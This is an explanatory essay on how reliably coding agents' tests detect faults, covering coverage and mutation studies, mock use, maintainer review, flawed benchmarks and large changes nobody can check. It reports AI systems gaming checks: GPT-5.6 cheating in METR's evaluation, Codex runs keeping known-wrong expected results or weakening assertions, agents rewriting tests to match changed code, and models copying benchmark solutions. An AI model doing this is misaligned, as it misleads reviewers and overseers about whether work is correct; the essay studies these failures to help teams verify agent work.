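A test can only catch a fault in code that it runs, so most research on agents' tests begins by measuring how much of the changed code the tests run. Fewer studies measure whether the tests would detect a fault, and hardly any check whether the tests' expected results are correct.

### How much of a change the tests run

Dipongkor and colleagues examined 4,882 agent pull requests, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. Of those that changed production code (the code users run), 49.6% also changed tests.

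They measured diff coverage for merged pull requests in projects they could build. Diff coverage is the share of a change's added executable lines that at least one test runs. They ran each project's whole test suite on the finished change, removed only the agent's edits to test files, and ran the suite again. The new code is the same in both runs, so any difference in coverage comes from the agent's tests. Suppose a change at the shop adds ten executable lines, and the suite runs eight of them with the agent's tests but five without. The agent's tests raised diff coverage by 30 percentage points.

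| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Average gain from the agent's tests | 15.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Gain for new features | 47.3 points | 13.0 points |
| Gain for bug fixes | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Pull requests with tests in which coverage rose | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Lines in error-handling blocks that no test ran | 86% | 81% |

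The 35.9% figure for Java understates how well the agents did. In 42.2% of the Java cases, existing tests already ran every changed line, so the agent's tests could not raise coverage of those lines. Excluding those cases, coverage rose in about half or more of the pull requests.

The Python result is harder to excuse because existing tests had rarely reached full coverage, and about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain did contain new tests, which ran other code. Dipongkor and colleagues can't say why. Some of those tests may have failed to start in the rebuilt projects, which would make the agents' work look worse than it was.

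Error-handling code runs when something else goes wrong, such as the timeout behind the shop's double charge. These situations are awkward to reproduce in a test. The Python figure is based on 1,356 lines, so the gap in Python is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Java figure is based on only 43.

### Whether people test more thoroughly

These percentages don't show that agents test less well than people, because the study included no human pull requests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that had traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java projects.

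Comparing people and agents within each project matters because agents are more common in some projects than in others. Suppose people include tests in 80% of their changes in project A and 40% in project B, while agents include them in 85% in A and 50% in B. If people's changes are split evenly between the projects but 90% of the agents' changes are in B, the overall rates are 60% for people and 53.5% for agents, even though agents include tests more often in both projects.

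Overall, 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the others changed test code. But for changes of the same size within the same project, the odds were 1.65 times as high with an agent, which would, for example, raise a 50% chance to 62%. Agent-supported pull requests were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

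Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage in 95 of the projects. Among pull requests that changed tests, the suite ran 51.3% of the new production lines in agent-supported changes and 48.1% in the others. The true difference could plausibly range from 3 percentage points in favour of people to 9 in favour of agents, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal. In both groups, the suite didn't run roughly half of the new lines.

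This fits with the low gains that Dipongkor and colleagues found, because the two studies use different baselines. Dipongkor and colleagues compared test suites with and without the agent's tests, whereas Milanese and colleagues compared agents with people. The studies also credit new tests differently. If existing tests run six of ten new lines and the agent's tests run the same six, Dipongkor and colleagues record no gain, while Milanese and colleagues record that the agent's tests reached all six covered lines.

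The samples differ too. Milanese and colleagues studied only Java, where Dipongkor and colleagues also found much better coverage than in Python. The agent-supported pull requests in the Milanese study are more recent, with 40% merged in March and April 2026, and developers may have written some of the code or tests.

In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. However, only 11 projects had such pull requests from both agents and people.

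*Testing with AI Agents* (2026), which analysed 2,232 commits that changed tests, also found that agents' tests increased coverage by amounts comparable to people's tests. The agents' tests were longer than people's and contained more assertions for their length. Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of the new tests in agent-supported changes had no explicit assertion, compared with 10.6% in other changes. Part of that difference may be because people more often put checks in shared helper functions, which the researchers didn't count.

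### What the rise in test-writing reflects

The share of agent pull requests that touch tests rose during 2025, but most of the rise came from one agent. In the monthly counts by Haque and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, when it opened about 69% of the pull requests in the sample. Devin stayed near a third from February to July, and Cursor was at 23% in July, so a team can't assume its agent followed the overall trend.

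Tests from Codex also had the fewest later edits. Test files from the initial submission changed later in 4% of Codex pull requests with tests, compared with 59% for Devin. The median Codex pull request with tests closed after about 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, which is too little time to read a change and its tests. Developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request, but if they didn't, the low revision rate is weak evidence that Codex wrote better tests.

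### Running a line without checking it

The tests for the shop's payment retries ran every line of the new function and still missed the double charge. Coverage shows which code no test has run, but a line counts as covered even if no assertion depends on its result.

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring whether tests detect faults. Researchers plant small faults in the code and count how many make a test fail. If they change the shop's "greater than or equal to 50" back to "greater than 50", the tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros run the changed line and still pass. Only the test with an order of exactly 50 euros fails, and the planted fault is then said to be "killed".

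Researchers at the company Code Metal used this method on 240 open-source projects in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026). They deleted all the human-written tests, told Codex, Claude Code and Cursor to write new ones, and then planted up to 120 faults per project. On average, each agent's tests detected more of these faults than the human-written tests did.

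The agents' lead over people was smaller in larger projects. In projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as people, and only Claude Code stayed far ahead. Many working codebases are much larger than that, so the overall average may overstate how well the agents would do on them.

Some of the lead also came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote over seven times as many as people did, and each covered 2.2 lines of production code, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. Thousands of small tests take little computing time to run, but a reviewer who wants to check the expected results has far more to read. Some of the tests also checked nothing useful, because they still passed after the researchers replaced the functions under test with empty ones.

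In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, Leith (2026) compared tests that Claude had written during several weeks of ordinary development with tests from Django and Pandas, two large and mostly human-written projects. For each test, he undid the change to production code that came with it and checked whether the test then failed.

| Measure | Claude's tests | Django | Pandas |
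|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when the change was undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults killed, in the lines the change touched | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults killed, in any code the test ran | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The tests by Claude come from Leith's own tool, a single project that may not be typical, so he added two projects maintained by others. Claude's tests caught 58.8% of the planted faults in the code they ran in AWX, and 44.8% in Quay. A Quay maintainer told him that Claude Code had mostly worked alone, writing the code and its tests from a ticket number. The Quay tests could plausibly be up to 7.8 points worse than Django's, so they support his conclusion somewhat less strongly.

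One of Claude's tests had a convincing description but didn't check what it described. The function under test looked up a file by its exact path and, if that failed, by part of its name. The test was meant to check that the exact match took priority, but its sample data contained only one file, so both methods found the same one. When Leith removed the exact match from the code, the test still passed. He found similar defects in the human-written tests, including a Django test that could never detect the missing warning it was meant to check for.

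### Tests that preserve the wrong behaviour

A test suite can get a high mutation score even if its expected results are wrong. If a test's expected result was copied from the output of the shop's original faulty code, the test would pass only when the fee on an order of 50 euros is 4.90 euros. If a researcher then planted a "fault" by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", the test would fail and the researcher would count the fault as detected, even though the change fixes the bug.

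Mutation testing therefore measures how well tests protect the current behaviour against later changes. That is much of what a team wants from tests of code that already works, but it is less useful to a reviewer deciding whether an unattended agent's new code was right to begin with. Pasternak and colleagues chose projects whose code already passed its human-written tests, so a test that copied the code's output as its expected result would usually have been correct.

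Even so, the agents sometimes kept expected results they had reason to doubt. Pasternak and colleagues examined the records of 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the finished tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, accepted whatever output malformed input produced, or contained assertions weakened until they no longer checked the intended property. In 15.3%, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested, and in 55.7% the record contained no measurement of coverage. All of these suites could pass, and a reviewer would have had to read the log to discover these problems.

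Better instructions helped. When Pasternak and colleagues warned Codex about these failures, its tests improved on most measures in a trial of 41 projects.

Leith cites a 2026 comparison on real Python bugs in which tests written by a model given the bug report and the fix detected 69% of the faults, while the projects' existing tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favors the model, because the bugs had reached the projects despite the existing tests. But it suggests that an agent can write useful tests when a person has already described what went wrong.

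Planted faults can still give a rough estimate of how often a change that passes its tests is defective. The full suite for Leith's tool missed 41% of the faults he planted across its code, almost the same share as the tests for a similarly sized part of Django. If real defects escaped as often, and 20% of changes were defective before testing, about 9% of the changes that passed would be defective. The share is probably higher for new behaviour, because planted faults resemble slips rather than misunderstandings. Leith also cites research showing that, among suites of similar size, a suite's mutation score (the share of planted faults it catches) is only weakly related to how many real faults it finds.

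### Stand-ins for real systems

The shop's payment test missed the double charge because its fake payment service behaved differently from the real one. Programmers often call such stand-ins mocks. They make tests fast and repeatable, and are sometimes the only reasonable option, since a test shouldn't charge real customers.

Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. In projects where agents were more active, the gap was slightly smaller, at 36% to 28%.

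Milanese and colleagues found no difference in mock use within their Java projects, but their estimate was imprecise. With an agent, the odds that a new test created a mock could have been from 39% lower to 19% higher. This result may differ from Hora and Robbes's because of the programming language, the comparison within projects, or both. Hora and Robbes did not compare tests within projects in the same way.

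Neither study checked whether the mocks behaved like the systems they replaced. A test with an accurate mock can be excellent, so the higher count shows that there were more opportunities for this kind of mistake, but it doesn't establish that more mistakes occurred.

### Changes that pass tests written by people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined changes that had passed tests that people wrote and kept hidden from the agent. A team might expect such tests to give better evidence than the agent's own.

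METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at issues from SWE-bench Verified, and those in the main analysis had all passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

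METR used this 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not all the rejected changes were wrong. Tests of behaviour can't detect problems with style or conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

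The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study shows that even independent tests miss many problems that a reviewer can find. An agent's own tests would probably have missed more, because an agent that misunderstands the issue can write the same mistake into its tests.

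### When a model exploits the test

A change can also pass because the model satisfied the check without doing the task. This prevented METR from giving a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the cheating as breaking the rules or using loopholes.

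| How METR scored runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, although all three come from the same set of runs. Leaving out the suspect runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer, and R&D World reports that the interval around the resulting 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

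A team that accepts changes because their tests pass is using the most generous of these rules, which counts every pass as a success. METR could choose a stricter rule only because it looked for cheating in the runs. It could have missed some cheating, so even 11.3 hours may be too high.

The result doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work. METR's tasks have a score to aim for, which may lead a model to do this more often than a request to fix a shipping fee would. On the other hand, the agent didn't write METR's tests, and an agent that writes its own can choose easier ones without breaking any rule.

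Evidence from everyday projects is thin. Milanese and colleagues looked for modified tests that had lost all their assertions, the most obvious way to weaken a test. They found this in 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in other pull requests. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in most projects the statistical model estimated that agents removed assertions less often. Some losses may be harmless because the programmer moved the check into a helper function. Milanese and colleagues reasonably conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people.

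The measure also misses subtler changes. If an agent replaces a correct expected value with a wrong one, the test keeps its assertion and the count doesn't change. The 11.1% of Codex runs with doubtful expected results includes some of these cases, but it can't be compared directly with the 0.79% because it is a share of runs, each of which may produce hundreds of tests, while the 0.79% is a share of individual tests.

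Deleted tests are just as hard to interpret, because an agent may delete a test because it fails or because the code it checked no longer exists. In the Java pull requests where agents' tests did not increase coverage, Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 new ones. In Milanese and colleagues' much larger sample, agent-supported changes deleted tests less often than people's changes did.

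### Faulty tests in benchmarks that people had checked

People also write faulty tests. People had screened the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. This share can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems with many failures, but the faulty problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

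METR's maintainers saw less of this. They reviewed changes that had failed the benchmark's tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. Both findings can be right, because a test that would reject some correct solutions doesn't affect the results until someone submits one of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. According to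 The Decoder, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since tests that reject correct solutions make its models look less capable. But it also reports faults that can make them look more capable, because tests that check too little can let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30).

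The true number of such tests may be higher. OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, and a test that wrongly accepts a solution leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks also had a reference solution to compare with the tests, whereas the reviewer at the shop has none and has about six minutes to review the whole change.

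## Changes that pass every test but that nobody can check

With an hour to spare, the reviewer at the shop could settle her doubts about most green changes, but some would keep her busy for days. A change is green but uncheckable when it passes every automated check, and finding out whether it is right would take more human time than anyone has for it, or more than redoing the work. If checking takes t hours, people can spare T hours, and redoing the work takes r hours, the change is uncheckable when

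t > min(T, r)

To redo the work, a person has to write the code or supervise the agent, because another unattended run would only produce another change to check. A change that nobody at the shop can check may still be correct, and a bank that sets aside two weeks for the review might be able to check it.

A change that passes every test can be wrong or unread and still be checkable. If a fix wrongly charges shipping on a 55-euro order, a customer will probably complain and the shop can correct the error that day. If a busy colleague approves a one-character diff without opening it, anyone with a free minute could still check it.

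threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (August 2026) describes a real candidate. A programmer's feature had seemed simple but grew to 50,000 lines of agent-written code. It appeared to work, but he considered the risk of an outage too great to release it unread. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks.

### What makes a change uncheckable

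Suppose the shop's programmer tells an agent in the evening to let customers pay in dollars as well as euros. In the morning she finds a 4,000-line pull request that passes every test.

The size of the change makes it hard to review, but the number of connections to other code can matter more. Four thousand lines of page layout would be much easier to check, because currency affects the basket, invoices, refunds and monthly accounts, and she has to understand all of these to judge the change.

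She also has no written requirement to compare the code with. If the exchange rate has changed since the purchase, a refund could return either the dollars the customer paid or the order's value in euros at today's rate. She can learn from the code which of these it does, but not which one the shop wants.

She also doesn't know why the agent rounds each item instead of the total. The colleague who wrote the old checkout could have told her whether the difference matters, but he has left the company.

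Programmers have begun to call this kind of gap cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between how well a person or team understands the software and how well their work requires them to understand it. The paper reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and finds repeated warnings that the gap can grow unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. One source uses "cognitive meltdown" for a system that no human can understand in any reasonable amount of time. The review collects practitioners' concerns but doesn't estimate how often these problems occur.

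### What splitting the change saves

At an assumed 400 lines an hour, the 4,000 lines take ten hours to read. A reviewer with 100 minutes a day for review would need six days and could read nothing else in that time.

If the agent had delivered ten changes of 400 lines each, the shop's four reviewers could have shared them and finished in a day and a half. Each change would have taken about an hour to review, which is short enough to read with full concentration, and the reviewers could have rejected one without losing the rest. If the agent had also waited for approval after each change, someone could have corrected the refund rule before the agent built the accounts on it, but the agent couldn't have finished the work overnight.

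Splitting still adds 100 minutes to the ten hours of reading, if it takes ten minutes to work out what each piece is for.

It also leaves gaps between the pieces. Ten pieces form 45 pairs. If two reviewers read three pieces each and the other two read two each, only 8 of those pairs have a reviewer who has read both pieces. In most of the other 37 pairs, the two pieces probably don't affect each other, but in some they may. For example, one reviewer might approve code that issues refunds at today's exchange rate, while another approves accounting code that assumes the rate on the day of purchase.

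Some practitioners avoid the problem by limiting how much code they ask for. In one source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review, a practitioner has a personal rule never to generate more than they can review in one sitting. At 400 lines an hour and 90 minutes a sitting, the limit is 600 lines. The rule keeps t small, but it gives up much of the speed that made unattended runs attractive.

### Approving, rejecting or asking for an explanation

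The reviewer still has to decide what to do with the 4,000 lines. Approving them causes her no trouble that day. She can reduce the risk by buying something in dollars and returning it. This takes ten minutes and tests the case she cares about most, but testing by hand covers only the cases she thinks of.

Rejecting the change wastes little except the agent's computing time. But the shop still wants to accept dollars, and a second attempt may bring another 4,000 lines the next morning. She also has to explain to a colleague why she is rejecting a change that passes every test and has no fault she can name. Rejection makes most sense if someone writes down the refund rule before the next attempt and asks for smaller pieces.

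Asking the agent to explain the change takes minutes. The explanation may show her which files matter, and it gives her claims to check. If she reads that refunds use today's rate, she may see at once that this is the wrong rule. But the explanation misses the same things as the agent's summary, and one source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that a model may "invent a confident-sounding reason" for a choice. Even if a good explanation cut the reading from ten hours to four, she would still need more than two days of her review time.

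### How unread tests become the standard

If she approves the change, the agent's tests become part of the suite that the server runs on every later change. In one of them, a customer buys goods for 100 euros and pays 110 dollars. By the time the customer returns the goods, 100 euros are worth 120 dollars, and the test requires a refund of 120 dollars, a rule that nobody at the shop chose.

Three months later, another agent is told to make refunds faster. It treats the existing tests as a description of what must not change, which is usually sensible, so it keeps the rule. A third agent builds a sales report on the same rule and adds tests for the report. When the accountant finally objects, a programmer corrects the refund and five tests fail.

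She now has to find out whether those tests enforce something the shop decided or something an agent guessed. The project's history may show that an agent wrote them, but not whether anyone agreed with them. Each unread test makes the suite a less reliable record of what people decided. Later agents could also spread the fake payment service that hid the double charge by reusing it in their own tests.

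Later changes also become harder to check. Suppose five changes of 4,000 lines each build on one another, and a reviewer has to read half of every earlier change to understand a new one. If nobody has read any of them, the first would take 10 hours to check, the second 15, and the fifth 30.

Putting off the reading can still save time overall. Reading all five changes as they arrived would have taken 50 hours, while a team that waits and only ever needs to understand the fifth spends 30. But the team can't choose when it will need to understand the code, and it may not have 30 hours during an outage.

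*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that chose to put off understanding code as long as it worked. When a bug appeared in code that people couldn't understand, some teams had an agent diagnose and repair it, and relied on regression tests, which check that existing behaviour hasn't broken. If nobody has read some of those tests, a repair can pass them and still preserve the original mistake.

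### Reviewers who can't keep up and authors who don't verify

A change may go through unchecked because the reviewer had too little time or because the author left the reviewer too much to do. Greiler distinguishes these two causes in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*. She calls the first "code review surrender", in which reviewers still value reviewing but can no longer keep up, so they skim changes, leave them waiting or let them through unread.

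She calls the second "code review exploitation". It happens when an author submits code without verifying it, so the reviewer is the first person who seriously tries to understand it. Reviewers can also feel exploited by an author who did verify the code, because nothing in the pull request credibly shows that.

The distinction matters for what a team should change. More review time would reduce surrender, but it wouldn't stop authors from passing their work on to others. If the shop's programmer spent ten hours verifying the 4,000 lines before submitting them, her colleague would have no reason to feel exploited but would still have ten hours of reading to do. The two problems can also make each other worse, since Greiler expects reviewers who feel exploited to stop reviewing carefully.

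She traces both to a change in how long review takes compared with the human work before it. Writing code used to take longer than reading it. If a colleague had spent three 40-hour weeks on the dollar payments, ten hours of review would have added about 8% to that time. The agent needed only a ten-minute instruction, so the review takes 60 times as long as the instruction.

Greiler trains teams in code review and bases her account mainly on that work, messages from engineers and public discussions. She doesn't measure how common either problem is, but she cites figures from Salesforce, where pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest ones levelled off or fell, which Salesforce took as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage meaningfully with every change. One would expect this pattern if nobody could check some of these changes, though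 large pull requests may also have contained more repetitive code that reviewers could safely skip.

### How well people understand code they didn't write

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much understanding people lose when a model writes the code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with the help of a chat model. For a third piece, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece and asked the participants to find them.

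| | Self-written | Written with a model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked "faults" that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Someone who reviews an unattended run is in the position of the participants in the last column. Those participants knew the code contained faults, had a written description of what it should do, and had only one short method to read, but they still missed a third of the faults. The reviewer of the dollar payments has 4,000 lines to read and no such description. However, the participants decided when to stop, and might have found more faults if they had kept looking.

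In this experiment, using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the time they then spent looking for faults. That is worthwhile for a single method, but several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

Participants also had to handle the model's code themselves, unlike someone who leaves an agent to work alone. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

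A weaker understanding didn't lead people to check more. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants verified the two kinds of code, and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described his approach as ["tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self"]. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student whose code worked well at first, but who found even the simplest syntax hard to understand when they wanted to change it.

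### Whether the code is harder to maintain

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the best experiment on whether generated code takes the next developer longer to change, as it should if the code is hard to understand. It found no slowdown. The study recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a small web application, with or without AI assistance. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

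Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the rest. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The resulting code didn't differ significantly in quality either, as scored by software that looks for patterns known to make code hard to read.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally a mess. It is weaker evidence about uncheckable changes, because the median AI-assisted developer added only 123 lines to an application of about 2,500, and 123 lines take under 20 minutes to read. The study also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so in most cases a person had probably been involved throughout. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt and excessive amounts of code as risks for later research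 to study.

The two developers who added the most code, about 10,800 and 3,100 lines, also got the two highest quality scores in the first group. Roughly 90% of the larger change was comments, tests and a library, so there was less to understand than the line count suggests. Still, a large change can be cleanly written, which makes it easier to read but doesn't show whether it follows the right refund rule.

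Evidence on later fixes is less reassuring but also less clear. He and colleagues say their quality measures, including the flat revert rate, are short-term and cannot capture defects, incidents or maintainability. They also cite Popescu and colleagues, who found that agents' code changed more after it was written than people's code did. Some of those later edits may be repairs, and others may extend new features. A better test would take similar unattended changes, some read closely before merging and some not, and count the hours people spend on them over the following year.

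### The search for a documented failure

None of the best-known cases is a complete example of this problem. In a complete example, a team would rely on passing tests to merge a change that nobody could check, the change would cause a production failure, and a published investigation would document it.

Cloudflare's vinext comes close to being a change that passes every test but that nobody can check. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how, in February 2026, one engineer and a model rebuilt a popular framework for making websites, and how customers were soon using the result in production. InfoQ (2026) reports that the model wrote both the code and the tests, and that code was merged when the tests passed. The checks included more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 tests taken from the original framework's suite.

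Within days, outside security researchers were finding vulnerabilities. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, reports a critical flaw that let people bypass the software's access checks. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) explains that the tests mostly covered what the software should do, whereas security flaws tend to lie in cases nobody wrote a test for. This shows that a large test suite can miss a serious fault in code accepted largely because it passed those tests. However, the flaw was a vulnerability, not a recorded attack or outage, and Sanglé-Ferrière's company sells AI code review.

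In February 2026, a faulty price feed at the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell valued a token worth around $2,200 at just over $1, which left the service with $1.78 million of bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a pull request co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6.

However, tests didn't replace review in this case. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the change passed an automated review, a human review and a vote with 99.1% in favour. It altered only four files, so it was small enough to check. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

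The lack of a clean case is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Companies seldom publish how closely they read a change that later failed, and a fault like the shop's refund rule may never cause a visible incident.

### Working software that nobody fully understands

A common reply is that nobody has ever fully understood most large programs. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this, noting that developers have always used libraries and copied code they didn't fully understand. In their view, a team needs to understand its code well enough for the work it has to do.

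The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, supports the reply. In May 2026, its creator Jarred Sumner merged a version that Claude had translated from the programming language Zig into Rust. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, counts 1,009,257 added lines, which would take more than a year to read full-time at 400 lines an hour. Liu (2026) objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no person has read all of it. He adds that passing the tests doesn't establish how the program behaves under stress or when several things happen at once.

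By July, though, Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. This shows that code nobody has fully read can work in wide use for at least some weeks, but it doesn't rule out the rare faults that worry Liu. Sumner also has an interest in the project's success because he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

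Bun also had advantages that the shop's dollar payments lack. The old version already defined the correct behaviour. In passages of his post quoted by skybrian, Sumner explains that the team could reuse its existing test suite because the tests didn't depend on the language the program was written in, so the agent didn't have to invent the expected results. The team also shipped a canary first, a trial version for people willing to accept problems.

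For a change without these advantages, a team can monitor the running software for signs of trouble and roll back to the previous version if a fault appears. How well this protects them depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the refund rule is wrong and costs the shop 200 euros a day, and that reading all 4,000 lines would find such a fault half the time. The reading costs 900 euros at 1.50 euros a minute. If monitoring would reveal the fault within a day, reading saves an expected 10 euros and isn't worth doing. If the accountant would notice it only after 90 days, reading saves an expected 900 euros and breaks even.

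Monitoring works best for obvious faults, such as crashes or slow pages. It can't distinguish an incorrect refund of 120 dollars from a correct one unless someone has specified the right amount, so the missing requirement makes errors hard to detect in monitoring, as it did in review. The programmer at threedots.tech often doesn't read user interface code if the result looks good and works. That is reasonable, because a glance at the page reveals many of the mistakes that matter.

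Rollback also can't recover money that has already left the shop, and after a week of sales in dollars, the old checkout may not be able to process the new orders. At Moonwell, people noticed the wrong price within minutes, but correcting it required a vote and a waiting period of five days, and the losses continued meanwhile.

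## Checks that do not depend on the agent that wrote the code

The agent at the shop wrote both the payment code and the fake service that tested it, so one wrong assumption about timeouts went into both. An independent check takes the right result from a source other than the agent, such as a colleague, an older program or the bank's records. Each of these checks takes somebody's time and misses certain kinds of mistake.

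### Tests written before the work starts

A colleague can write down a few expected results before the agent begins. For the dollar payments, one test might simulate a purchase for 110 dollars, a change in the exchange rate and a return, then check that the refund is 110 dollars. To write that check, she has to choose a refund rule, which nobody at the shop did when the agent worked from the instruction alone. Writing three such tests might take her 15 minutes, compared with ten hours to read the agent's 4,000 lines afterwards.

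A colleague's tests cover only the cases she thinks of, and people who work separately often overlook the same ones, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Her tests would probably catch the double charge if she knows that a payment can go through despite a timeout, but would otherwise miss it.

The agent must also be unable to change the colleague's tests. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent may alter what the program does and then "fix" the test to match. If the server runs its own copy of the colleague's tests, the agent's edits to them have no effect.

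### Mutation testing of the agent's tests

A team with no time to write tests can at least use mutation testing to find out how weak the agent's tests are. A mutation-testing tool plants small faults in the finished code, one at a time, and checks whether the tests detect each one. If the tests detect 30 of 50 faults, the mutation score is 60%, and the other 20 faults "survive".

Each surviving mutation shows a specific way the code could be wrong without any test failing. In the shop's retry code, the tool might reduce the attempts from three to two. The agent's tests would still pass, because none of them covers a payment that succeeds on the third attempt. The agent can add a test for that case in seconds.

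The tool uses computing time but hardly any human time until someone reads the survivors, which are the planted changes the tests missed. Reading 20 survivors at three minutes each takes an hour. Some of that time is for reading changes that don't affect what the program does. If 4 of the 20 are like this, the tests detected 30 of 46 real faults, or 65%.

The score also depends on which faults the tool plants. Traditional tools follow fixed rules, such as swapping one comparison for another. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), these rules often fail to capture the variety of real faults. Language models can plant more realistic faults, but they may also plant ones that are easy to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models that weren't given the existing tests planted faults in 164 small programming problems, and those tests caught between 68% and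 87% of the faults, depending on the model.

Mutation testing still can't expose a misread requirement, because it uses the finished code as the standard for correct behavior. The double charge remains even if the agent adds tests that detect 15 of the 20 surviving mutants and raise the mutation score to 90%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults that break a written requirement. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed specification, a working program and an average of 74 faulty versions for each of 165 open-source applications. Each faulty version was built to break one requirement. The agents had to write a full test suite from the specification alone. A second agent at the shop would be in much the same position if it wrote tests without seeing the first agent's code.

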